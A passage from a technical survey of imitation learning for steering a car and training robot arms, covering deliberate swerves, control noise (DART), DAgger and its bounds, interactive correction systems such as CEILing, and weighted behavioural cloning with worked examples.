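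In the third row, "well spread" means that the expert's states have a probability density that varies gradually over some region, with little probability near the edge. Plain behavioural cloning is then enough if its error on the recorded states is already small. A careful driver on a straight road doesn't produce such data, so someone or something has to push the car off its line.

### Mistakes on purpose

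The demonstrator can deliberately push the car off course, as in Beck and colleagues' swerves. A driver has to steer towards the edge of the lane before recovering from it, so the record contains bad actions along with every recovery, and the learner needs scores to tell them apart.

An older and simpler fix also separates the mistake from the recovery. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes repeatedly turning the network's learning off, driving off course, turning learning back on and then recovering. The switch is in effect a critic with two scores, 0 and 1. The lecture calls this a crude solution that is time-consuming, unreliable and possibly dangerous in traffic. With a human critic, the driver no longer has to work a switch while swerving, but the swerving is just as dangerous. Graded scores can also distinguish a prompt recovery from a hesitant one.

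Swerving also leaves a gap in the record. On the way out, the car passes through states such as "half a metre right of centre and pointing right". If the driver always turns back at one metre, the only action recorded in that state is the bad one, to keep going. A drifting learner will pass through the same state, where the record contains one rejected angle and no good one, as in the three-action problem. The driver can fill the gap by turning back at a different distance each time, so that some swerves end where others continue.

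Safety limits how far out the driver can go. Beck and colleagues recorded their swerves in a simulator, so nobody was at risk. Outside a simulator, an hour of swerving needs an empty road and a driver who doesn't misjudge the edge. Even then, some states will go unrecorded, because nobody will deliberately enter a skid at speed or face an oncoming lorry.

Gaps of this kind may be harmless, because a learner that reliably turns back at one metre doesn't need to know what to do at three. But its safety then depends on staying inside the band the driver was willing to explore, and a patch of ice can carry the car out of that band however well the learner steers.

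### Noise in the controls

Alternatively, the equipment can introduce the errors. The driver steers as well as possible while the steering system adds random deviations to each command. The car ends up in slightly wrong positions and the driver corrects. The record keeps only the driver's commands, without the added noise. Every recorded action is then an attempt at the right one, so this method doesn't need a critic's scores, which are necessary only when the human makes the errors.

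Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed this idea for robots. They reasoned that the noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained learner will make. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, they show that

$$\big|\text{loss on recorded runs} - \text{loss on the learner's runs}\big| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's runs differ from the noisy demonstrations. They also prove that Gaussian noise always lowers $D$ when the learner makes some errors. This is weaker than it sounds. Without noise, a deterministic demonstrator has no chance of producing the learner's wrong action, so $D$ is infinite and any amount of noise makes it finite. And since the two losses can't differ by more than $T$ anyway, the bound is informative only when $D$ is below 2.

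DART works in rounds because the learner's final errors are unknown until training ends. In each round, it collects demonstrations, trains a policy, and measures how far the policy's commands differ from the demonstrator's on the recorded states. It then sets the next round's noise to match that difference, scaled by a guess at the final error. The learner never moves the robot, but its errors affect what the next round records. DART therefore breaks the strict form of the ban on exploration, though noise fixed in advance would comply.

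On a simulated humanoid, DART reduced the demonstrator's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. When four people trained a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than behavioural cloning on average. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves, which may be false of humans. For example, a driver whose wheel seems to slip may well slow down or grip harder.

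In 2025, theory caught up with the simple version. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse noise of a fixed size $\sigma$, added equally in all directions, with no rounds and no learner involved. Half of the runs are noisy and half are clean. They assume that the expert and the system are smooth, that the system is stable under the expert's control, and that $\sigma$ stays below a limit set by the smoothness. Up to constants, they prove that

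$$J_{\text{run}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\, J_{\text{demo}}.$$

$J_{\text{demo}}$ is the learner's total squared error on the mixed recordings. $J_{\text{run}}$ is the total squared gap between the learner's run and the expert's, in states and actions, with each step capped at 1. The factor $T$ replaces the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved unavoidable for clean data from such systems. The two results are compatible because the noise changes the data.

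The noise doesn't have to reach every state. A learner's mistakes affect the system through its actions, so noise in the demonstrator's actions pushes the system in the same directions as those mistakes would. The directions in which errors grow fastest get the most examples.

Two details of the procedure turn out to matter:

- The label must be the clean command. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training on the noisy command was catastrophic at high noise levels, while clean labels improved performance.
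- Some runs must be clean too. Noise shifts the path of a nonlinear system, so noisy runs alone can leave an error proportional to $\sigma^4$ however low the training error gets.

With both in place, adding more noise helped, up to a point. The method matched DAgger and DART on simulated robots, although it collected data without using the learner or its errors. Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without observing the state in between. Chunking prevents exponential growth in errors without any new data, but only in systems that are stable on their own. It performed very badly on HalfCheetah, which is not stable on its own, and it seems no more promising for steering a car.

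These guarantees don't extend to deliberate swerves, where the recorded actions on the way out are intentionally wrong. They don't strictly cover human drivers either, because the theory assumes an expert whose action depends only on the current state, while people react late, anticipate and remember the last bump. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tried the noise method with a scripted expert that broke this condition. Performance improved in some settings, but the results didn't clearly show that policies could work with shorter chunks. The paper doesn't treat this as a clean test, partly because such an expert's actions also reflect the noise.

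The noise level $\sigma$ is also hard to choose. By the bound above, halving it quadruples the limit on the error, but too much noise breaks the smoothness condition and puts the driver at risk. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) sets the level from the policy's own behaviour. In simulation, this method came within 2 points of the best fixed level chosen in hindsight and beat a version of DAgger without added noise by 2.8 points. But it lets the learner act between corrections, which the ban on exploration forbids, so under the ban someone has to choose the level before seeing the learner fail.

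*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) proposes generating training data instead of collecting new demonstrations. A model learns which observations and actions occur together in the existing recordings, then generates new pairs. These pairs may help a network interpolate between existing examples. They can't help the learner distinguish between two worlds that yield the same recordings, because the generator would produce the same pairs in both.

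## Aggregation: what DAgger guarantees and why it needs the learner to act

Swerving on purpose and adding noise to the controls both change the data the human records. DAgger instead lets the learner drive while an expert labels the states it reaches. This violates the ban on exploration, but the proof of its guarantee shows what is missing from data recorded without exploration.

### The algorithm

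Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger in this form:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions. This is behavioural cloning.
2. The trained learner drives. In each state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken, but the learner's action moves the vehicle.
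3. The new pairs join the old ones, and the learner trains again on the combined dataset.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $N$ rounds. The output is the policy that does best in validation.

An early learner makes many mistakes and can fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. The algorithm therefore allows the expert to share control. In round $i$, the expert's action is executed with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise:

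$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi_i$ the learner's. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, and the expert's share then shrinks. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, halving it each round took Mario an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, against 2,980 when the learner had full control from the second round. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without help, Mario spent the early rounds stuck against obstacles, which produced many copies of the same state.

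The guarantee holds only if the expert's share of control, $\beta_i$, falls towards zero. Over a run of $T$ steps, the distribution of states visited under shared control differs from the one the learner would produce alone by at most $2T\beta_i$, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With $T=100$, this bound is uninformative unless $\beta_i$ is below 0.01. If the share starts at 1 and halves each round, it first drops below 0.01 in round eight.

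A second test used a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering, at about 1,000 examples per lap. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds. Earlier policies did fall off, and each time the game put the kart back in the middle of the track, which would not happen on a real road.

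### The bounds, with numbers

Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate, the average probability that it chooses a different action from the expert. For behavioural cloning, $\varepsilon$ is measured on the expert's states, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

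$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

In the worst case, a learner that errs at one step does not recover for the rest of the run and incurs a loss of up to $T$. The chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the extra cost is at most 100. No run can cost more than 100, so the bound is vacuous, as it is whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/T$. Errors can still compound, though. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If it errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own predictions, compared with one if errors did not compound.

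The DAgger bound needs one more quantity. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate on its own states is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner takes over from the expert one step at a time. In the first run the expert makes every decision, and in the last the learner does. Each run replaces one expert action from the previous run with a learner action, in a state the learner has reached by itself. This leaves the cost unchanged if the two actions agree and raises it by at most $u$ if they differ. Over $T$ such changes, with an average disagreement of $\varepsilon$, the cost rises by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

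| Error rate, with $T=100$ | Cloning, $T^2\varepsilon$ | DAgger, $u=1$ | DAgger, $u=10$ | DAgger, $u=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 (vacuous) | 1 | 10 | 100 (vacuous) |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

So DAgger's bound grows in proportion to $T$ only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. A driver can usually correct a small drift within a couple of seconds, which keeps $u$ small. If a wrong turn puts the car in a ditch, $u$ is close to the number of steps left and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. The columns also measure $\varepsilon$ on different states, and an error rate of 0.01 is easier to reach on an expert's clean laps than on a learner's erratic ones.

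It remains to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states, even though those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat each round as one turn in a prediction game. The learner commits to a policy, and its loss is the error on the states that policy visits. Choosing the policy that fits all earlier rounds best is a known strategy for such games. For suitable losses it has no regret, which means that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Write $\varepsilon_N$ for that policy's loss over all $N$ rounds. The average policy in the sequence then does nearly as well as $\varepsilon_N$ on its own states, and the best one does at least as well as the average. The full bound is

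$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, with unlimited data in each. For $u=10$ and $T=100$ that is on the order of 1,000 rounds, whereas the experiments used 20. The theory explains why the method works better than it predicts how much data a project needs.

### Which premises survive the ban

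| Premise | Under the ban on exploration, with scores |
|---|---|
| The training states come from the learner's own runs, with the expert's share of control falling to zero | Fails. A human makes every decision, so $\beta_i$ stays at 1 |
| Each state comes with the correct action | Fails where the demonstrator erred. A score of $-0.4$ doesn't say what to do instead |
| Some policy in the class has a low error on the combined data | Can hold, but only the demonstrator's states are available to check it |
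| The training method has no regret, for example because the loss is strongly convex | Unaffected by the ban, but doubtful for neural networks |
| The expert can recover cheaply from any mistake the learner makes (small $u$) | Unaffected by the ban. Depends on the road and the speed |

The missing labels are easier to supply than the missing learner states, because a critic with a steering wheel already gives rough corrections. Even a very careful critic can't supply the states the learner would visit.

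### Costs instead of corrections

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so steering 2 degrees too little on an empty road counts as much as steering into a bridge. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, addressed this with AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"), an algorithm that uses the costs of actions and whose labels resemble scores.

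*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) sets out the steps. The learner acts until a random time $t$, then takes an exploratory action $a$ in the state $s$ it has reached, and the expert acts from there to the end of the run. The total cost from $t$ onwards is a sample of $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, the cost of taking $a$ and then letting the expert continue. The algorithm adds the state, time, action and cost to the dataset and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low expected cost.

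The resulting bound on the extra cost is $T$ times the sum of two errors, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. The first error is the regret of the training method, and the second is how much the best available policy's cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost action, averaged over the learner's states. The bound has no separate factor $u$ because the labels already include the cost of each mistake.

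AggreVaTe is harder to reconcile with the ban on exploration than DAgger is. Both need the learner to drive, but AggreVaTe also deliberately tries an exploratory action. It is slow because each run yields a single label, so matching the 21,000 scored images in Beck and colleagues' dataset would take 21,000 runs.

A critic could in principle supply the same number without the run, by judging how things would turn out if a competent driver took over. That would remove the need for the exploratory action and the 21,000 runs. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that it is unclear how to estimate these values when the learner sees no rewards, and a critic is one possible source. But the bound averages over the states the learner reaches, and the critic has seen only the states the demonstrator reached.

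### Two systems that combine scores and corrections

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, trained a robot arm with both kinds of feedback. Their system, CEILing, starts from ten demonstrations. The arm then acts 20 times a second, using images from a camera on its wrist, while a teacher watches with a remote control. Training minimises

$$L(s,a) = -q \log \pi_\theta(a|s),$$

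which is weighted behavioural cloning with the weight $q$ set by the teacher:

- $q=1$ for actions the teacher lets pass.
- $q=0$ from the moment the teacher marks the run as bad until they switch the label back.
- $q=\alpha$ for actions the teacher corrects, where $\alpha$ is the number of uncorrected examples divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects one step in five, $\alpha$ is 4, and the corrected steps together count as much as all the others.

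A weight of zero removes an example from the loss, so the arm ignores bad actions and never learns to avoid them.

Ten people trained a simulated arm on four tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after training, over three runs per method and task, each with a different person. All the interactive methods began with the same ten demonstrations and continued for 100 attempts.

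| Method | Close microwave | Push button | Lift saucepan lid | Unplug charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 10 demonstrations | 78 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 88 | 80 | 56 | 74 |
| Scores only (keep good actions, drop bad) | 81 | 41 | 42 | 32 |
| HG-DAgger (keep corrected actions only) | 71 | 75 | 76 | 73 |
| IWR (keep everything, weight corrections more) | 89 | 91 | 85 | 83 |
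| CEILing | 92 | 94 | 96 | 95 |

Adding only scores to the ten demonstrations improved results by 3 to 16 points, and on three of the tasks corrections added far more. Comparing IWR with CEILing shows what scores add once corrections are available, because CEILing's teachers could also discard bad actions they had failed to correct. This added 3 points on two tasks and 11 or 12 on the others. With three runs per figure, the small differences could be chance.

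The weak result for scores alone is discouraging, but it isn't a direct test of the problem here. Those teachers scored the clumsy actions of a half-trained arm, and Chisari and colleagues suspect that badly timed button presses let poor actions into the data. A record of human driving contains better actions, and a critic working from video can get the timing right. On a physical arm, CEILing succeeded in 83% to 95% of attempts on four other tasks, after at most 61 minutes of training per task.

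ICREATe, a later system for tasks with a fixed list of actions, also lets the teacher punish actions. It converts each piece of feedback into a row of targets $L_i$, one per action, and minimises $-\sum_i L_i \log \pi(a_i|s)$. The target is 1 for a demonstrated or praised action and 0 for all the others, and punishment reverses these values.

If "left" is punished in the coverage example, which has three steering actions, the loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability equally between "straight on" and "right". This split also has the best guarantee when nothing else is known. With more actions, the targets can lead the policy to give a demonstrated action a low probability. If there are ten actions, and the teacher has demonstrated one and punished another in the same state, the targets add up to 2 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the punished one and 1 for each of the other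 eight. The best-fitting policy then gives the demonstrated action a probability of only 20%. This does little harm in ICREATe, which executes the most probable action, but a policy that sampled its actions would usually choose one that the teacher had not demonstrated.

ICREATe also requests feedback when its network's uncertainty is high, either because a state is new or because earlier feedback on it was contradictory. If the teacher doesn't respond within about 1.3 seconds, the silence counts as praise. In tests on four simple games with simulated teachers who were wrong 40% of the time, ICREATe outperformed HG-DAgger, CEILing and a version of TAMER. That error rate favors a method built to detect contradictions, so the ranking might change with careful teachers. In three of the games, ICREATe did better when all the feedback was corrections than when half of it was scores. On a physical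 arm, it learned to intercept a sliding object in about 20 minutes.

In both systems, the robot acts throughout training while a teacher stands by to correct or stop it. Neither system learns from a fixed record.

### Taking over in time

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the human expert decide when to intervene. The learner drives until the expert takes the controls, and the expert's actions during the takeover become training data. Other variants have the robot request help when it is uncertain. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the whole family as one loop. In each state, the loop gets an action from both the expert and the learner, chooses which to execute, and stores the expert's. Plain DAgger almost always executes the learner's action, while HG-DAgger switches to the expert's when the human is worried. If the rule always selects the expert's action, the method reduces to behavioural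 cloning, because the learner's predictions are never executed.

The faster a mistake becomes serious, the less risk a human takeover removes. At 20 metres per second, a heading error of 1 degree moves a car about 28 centimetres sideways during a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which leaves plenty of room to recover. An error of 10 degrees moves it 2.8 metres, most of the width of a lane. Human gating therefore protects well against slow drift but poorly against the sudden errors an untrained network can make, so it suits a slow robot arm at a table much better than a car.

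Takeovers also limit what the learner sees. If the human always intervenes half a metre from the centre, the data include recoveries from there but none from a metre out. The deployed policy can drift that far because nobody stops it. This gap closes if interventions become rare as the learner improves, since the expert's share then falls as the theory requires. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that aggregation helps only when the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

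### Does interaction really beat cloning?

The contrast between $T^2\varepsilon$ and $uT\varepsilon$ influenced research for more than a decade, but Foster, Block and Misra challenged it in 2024. According to Viano and colleagues' summary of the result, the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods disappears when the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy.

The older bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, takes the per-step error $\varepsilon$ as given. But $n$ recorded runs contain $nT$ labelled steps, so if one network makes the decisions at every step, longer runs also give it more training data, and $\varepsilon$ can shrink roughly as $1/(nT)$. The bound then becomes roughly $T/n$, which grows only linearly in $T$.

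The logarithmic loss extends this argument to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses, which don't depend on the policy. Minimising $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ therefore fits the distribution of complete runs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, let $\delta$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. The extra cost is at most $\delta$ times the largest possible total cost. With enough runs, $\delta$ is small regardless of how many steps each run has.

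This argument requires a policy class that contains the expert's policy and doesn't become more complex as runs get longer. It doesn't carry over to continuous steering angles, where Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bounds apply. Even where the argument holds, it guarantees only that the learner will match the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator swerves on purpose, a learner that matches perfectly will swerve too.

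Viano and colleagues found that interaction can still help despite this challenge, because it changes what the learner has to represent. Suppose an expert passes obstacles on the left or right out of habit, and both sides are equally good. A cloned policy has to reproduce the habit, but a learner that only needs to know how good each action is can ignore it. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own runs and provably approaches the expert's performance as long as its model can represent the expert's action values. The number of queries in the bound grows as the fifth power of the run length, so the bound shows what is possible but doesn't give a practical estimate of how many are needed. In simulation, with networks smaller than the expert's, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method.

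They also prove that interaction is necessary for this benefit. Without stronger assumptions, any method that learns only from recorded expert runs needs data in proportion to the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. The proof covers records of states and actions without scores. A critic who scored actions by their true value would add information that these records lack, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning from scored demonstrations.

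Experimental evidence also favours interaction. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared several computer experts on an assignment problem, and interactive training gave lower average costs than cloning for all of them. The gain was largest for an expert with full information, which the learner lacked. Interactive training more than doubled the training time for one of the other experts.

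Some interactive methods limit how widely the learner explores. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes starting the learner in states taken from the expert's demonstrations, so it doesn't have to find the useful ones itself. On a road, this would mean placing the car partway through a recorded swerve and letting the network drive from there.

### Aggregation while a human drives

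Under the strict ban, new rounds of data collection have to follow a plan made in advance, so they amount to collecting a larger dataset at the start. Something closer to DAgger is possible if the learner's predictions can guide new recordings, even though it never acts on them. After the first round of training, the demonstrator drives again while the network predicts actions. Where its predictions differ from good driving, the demonstrator records more recoveries, the critic scores them, and the network is retrained on all the data. DART needs the same relaxation of the ban to adjust its noise.

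Silent predictions reveal errors only in states the human visits, and dangerous errors can look tiny there. A network that is always 1 degree off looks nearly perfect in every frame, and its error is well within the 5 degrees that the Backseat Driver rule tolerates. A simple model of the car's motion could predict where a steady error would take the car, so that the demonstrator can start recoveries from that position. But such a model is least reliable in skids and near other traffic, where the data would be most valuable.

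The procedure forfeits the guarantee that training error equals error on the learner's own states. A weaker bound follows from the coverage ratio $C$ defined earlier. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrator did, its error rate on its own states is at most $C$ times its error rate $\varepsilon$ on the recorded ones, so

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTC\varepsilon.$$

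DAgger needs no such factor in its later rounds, because the learner supplies the states itself. Without those rounds, the extra cost for $u=5$, $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ is at most $5C$, a bound that becomes vacuous at $C=20$. The bound is also vacuous if the learner can reach a state that nobody recorded, and nobody can measure $C$ without letting the learner act. The bound further assumes that every recorded state comes with the right action, which is true in a scored record only where the demonstrator happened to take that action.

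## Non-negative weights: copying the better demonstrations more

Where the demonstrator took a wrong action, plain behavioural cloning copies it. The most cautious way to use the critic's scores is to make those actions count for less. Weighted behavioural cloning minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where the weight $w_i$ rises with the score $f_i$. With a fixed list of actions, no term in this sum can fall below zero, so the loss has a floor. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give this as the reason why training language models only on positively rewarded examples is stable. (Weights below zero remove the floor.) They also point out the price, which is that the model learns nothing from its failures and stays closer to the policy that produced the data.

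There are four common choices of weight:

- **Filtering** sets $w=1$ if the score reaches a threshold and $w=0$ otherwise. Beck filtered by correction, dropping every action that the critic would have changed by more than a set amount. CEILing's weights of 0 and 1 are also a filter.
- **Linear** weights equal the score where it is positive and zero elsewhere, or the score plus a constant that keeps every weight non-negative.
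- **Exponential** weights are $w=e^{\beta f}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply they favour high scores, and $\beta=0$ gives plain cloning.
- **Confidence** weights are estimates of how likely it is that the action was right. Beck's 2020 paper also tried dividing by the size of the correction, $1/|f|$.

### The policy that the weights aim at

In a state $s$, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a|s)$. With enough data, the average loss in that state approaches $-\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)$. Let $Z(s)=\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)$ be the average weight there. Dividing the loss by $Z(s)$ turns it into the cross-entropy between the distribution $\mu w/Z$ and the learner's policy, and cross-entropy is smallest when the two are equal. So if the policy class is rich enough, the learner ends up with

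$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

This is the demonstrator's own behaviour, reweighted. An action that the demonstrator never took keeps a probability of zero under any choice of weights.

Suppose a car is half a metre right of centre and pointing right. The demonstrator, who is often deliberately swerving away from the centre at this point, steers further right 50% of the time (score $-0.8$), holds straight 30% of the time (score $0.2$) and steers left 20% of the time (score $1$).

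| Weight | Right | Straight | Left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 50% | 30% | 20% | $-0.14$ |
| Filter, $f>0$ | 0% | 60% | 40% | $0.52$ |
| Filter, $f\ge 0.5$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | $1.00$ |
| Linear, $f$ if positive | 0% | 23.1% | 76.9% | $0.82$ |
| Linear, $1+f$ | 11.6% | 41.9% | 46.5% | $0.46$ |
| Exponential, $\beta=1$ | 19.8% | 32.3% | 47.9% | $0.39$ |
| Exponential, $\beta=5$ | 0.0% | 2.7% | 97.3% | $0.98$ |

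The choice of weights matters a good deal. With mild exponential weights, the policy still steers the car towards the edge one time in five. One advantage of exponential weights over linear ones is that the policy doesn't change if a lenient critic adds 0.3 to every score (letting the best one exceed 1), because all the weights grow by the same factor. With the weight $1+f$, the same leniency raises the probability of steering right from 11.6% to 21.6%.

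Confidence weights fit the same formula, but they can also let the learner recover one particular driver's policy. Suppose the record mixes a good driver's actions with a bad driver's, and $w(s,a)$ is the true probability that an action came from the good one. By Bayes' rule, $\mu w$ is then proportional to the good driver's policy, so the learner recovers exactly that policy. If $(1+f)/2$ happened to be this probability, the weight $1+f$ would give the same policy, since halving every weight doesn't change what the learner recovers. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive the whole family in a similar way in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*. They treat success as a random event and weight each action by its probability of success, which they can model with exponential weights or filters.

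### Why the average score can't fall

Every reweighted policy in the table scores higher on average than the demonstrator. This holds in general. Under the new policy, the average score in a state is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[wf]/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]$, and subtracting the demonstrator's average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[wf]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(f,w)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}.$$

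The sign of the covariance follows from comparing two actions $a$ and $a'$ drawn independently from the demonstrator. If the weight never falls as the score rises, then $f(a)-f(a')$ and $w(a)-w(a')$ never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance, so the gain is at least zero, and it is positive whenever the demonstrator takes two actions that differ in both weight and score.

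For the weight $1+f$ in the example, the covariance is the variance of the scores, 0.512, and the average weight is 0.86. The gain is $0.512/0.86 \approx 0.60$, which raises the average score from $-0.14$ to $0.46$.

### From better scores to better driving

A higher average score in each state doesn't by itself mean a better drive, because the learner's actions also change which states come next. The two are connected if the score is the demonstrator's advantage, $A^\mu$. Let the learner drive from state $s$, and add up the demonstrator's advantage for every action it takes. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals $r_t+\gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, each $V^\mu$ after the first cancels against the one from the step before, which leaves

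$$V^\pi(s)-V^\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

This is Kakade and Langford's 2002 performance difference lemma. The demonstrator's advantages average zero in each state under the demonstrator's own policy, so by the covariance result they average at least zero under the reweighted policy. Each term in the sum is therefore at least zero on average, whichever states the learner visits, so the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator from every starting state.

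*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a family of reweightings that includes the exponential one. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proved that the total reward can't fall for any weight that is bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing in the advantage. Neither proof requires knowing $\mu$, which is useful when the demonstrator is a person.

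This argument works in whatever states the learner reaches, but it doesn't eliminate covariate shift, because the learner must also have the right policy in those states and can only get it from data. For example, if ten successive states all had the frequencies and scores in the $\beta=5$ row of the table, the demonstrator would steer left ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts, while the learner would do it three times in four. The learner would therefore often reach states at the end of such a run that are almost certainly missing from the record.

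Wang and colleagues' second bound accounts for imperfect copying. If the learned policy differs from the ideal reweighted one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\delta$, the bound subtracts $\sqrt{2\delta}\,M/(1-\gamma)$ from the guaranteed gain, where $M$ is the learned policy's largest advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=1$, a divergence of only 0.0001 lowers the guaranteed gain by 1.4. The divergence is averaged over the states that the ideal policy would visit, but the data come from states the demonstrator visited. Wang and colleagues call substituting the demonstrator's states a heuristic.

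### When the score is not the demonstrator's advantage

If the critic scores by $Q^*$, weighting still raises the average $Q^*$ in each state, but the learner can do worse. In the earlier case of a gap between two lorries, going through scores 10 and braking scores 6. If the demonstrator picks each half the time, a learner trained with linear weights goes through 62.5% of the time. If the learner hits a lorry on one attempt in five, going through is worth $-2$ to it, and the weighting lowers its average value at the gap from 2 to 1.

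The Backseat Driver rule raises a different problem, because better steering doesn't always score higher. In the earlier examples, a filter at zero would keep the turn that fell 45 degrees short and drop the one that went 6 degrees too far. The covariance result still holds for the scores, but it doesn't establish anything about safety when a worse action can score higher.

### Weights that compare states

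Only differences in weight between actions in the same state affect the ideal policy. If a weight is the product of a factor for the state and a factor for the action, the state's factor cancels in $\mu w/Z$. But a real network has limited capacity, and training prioritizes states with a large $Z$. In the earlier example of $Q^*$ scores, exponential weights with $\beta=1$ give the small wobble in the lane centre about 55 times the weight of the best recovery at the lane edge.

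Subtracting each state's average score before setting the weights helps with this, and with exponential weights it leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Camera images don't repeat, so the average has to be estimated, usually with a second network. Under exponential weights, states where the scores vary more then tend to get more total weight, which seems reasonable because the choice of action matters there.

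A filter with one threshold for the whole record can do more damage, because it can remove every example from some states. If every recovery from the lane edge scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter deletes all the data from the edge, and the learner has to extrapolate there, where mistakes are most dangerous. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that BAIL, another filtering method, may exclude all the examples in some states.

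### One action per image

The formula $\mu w/Z$ assumes that the record contains several actions from the same state, which is rare with camera images. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that when each recorded state appears with only one action, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a method with exponential weights, converges to a policy that gives every recorded action a probability of 1. The weights then make no difference, because a network that fits every example perfectly doesn't have to favor some over others.

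One paper tested AWR on a game called BitFlip. The player sees $N$ bits and flips one at each of five steps, gaining 1 point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 point for the reverse. AWR's results began to deteriorate at $N=8$, which gives 1,280 states. With 20 to 30 bits, it struggled to turn even a single 0 into a 1. The paper's alternative to AWR still did well at $N=30$, but it draws several possible actions in each state from a known policy and judges them with a learned value function. A human demonstrator's policy isn't known in this way.

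The main guarantee requires a policy class rich enough to represent $\mu w/Z$, but when each image comes with only one action, a network that rich can also memorise the whole record, including the bad actions. Positive weights help only as long as the network treats similar images alike.

Suppose two nearly identical images are labelled with steers of 10 degrees left (score 1) and 10 degrees right (score $-0.5$). With squared error and $\beta=1$, a network that can't distinguish the images steers 6.4 degrees left in both, while one that can distinguish them steers 10 degrees right in the second. A filter instead drops the second image from the loss, so the network's output there depends on what it learned from the similar images that were kept. This may be part of why earlier work on offline reinforcement learning found that binary weights often work better, a finding Abdolmaleki and colleagues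 mention.

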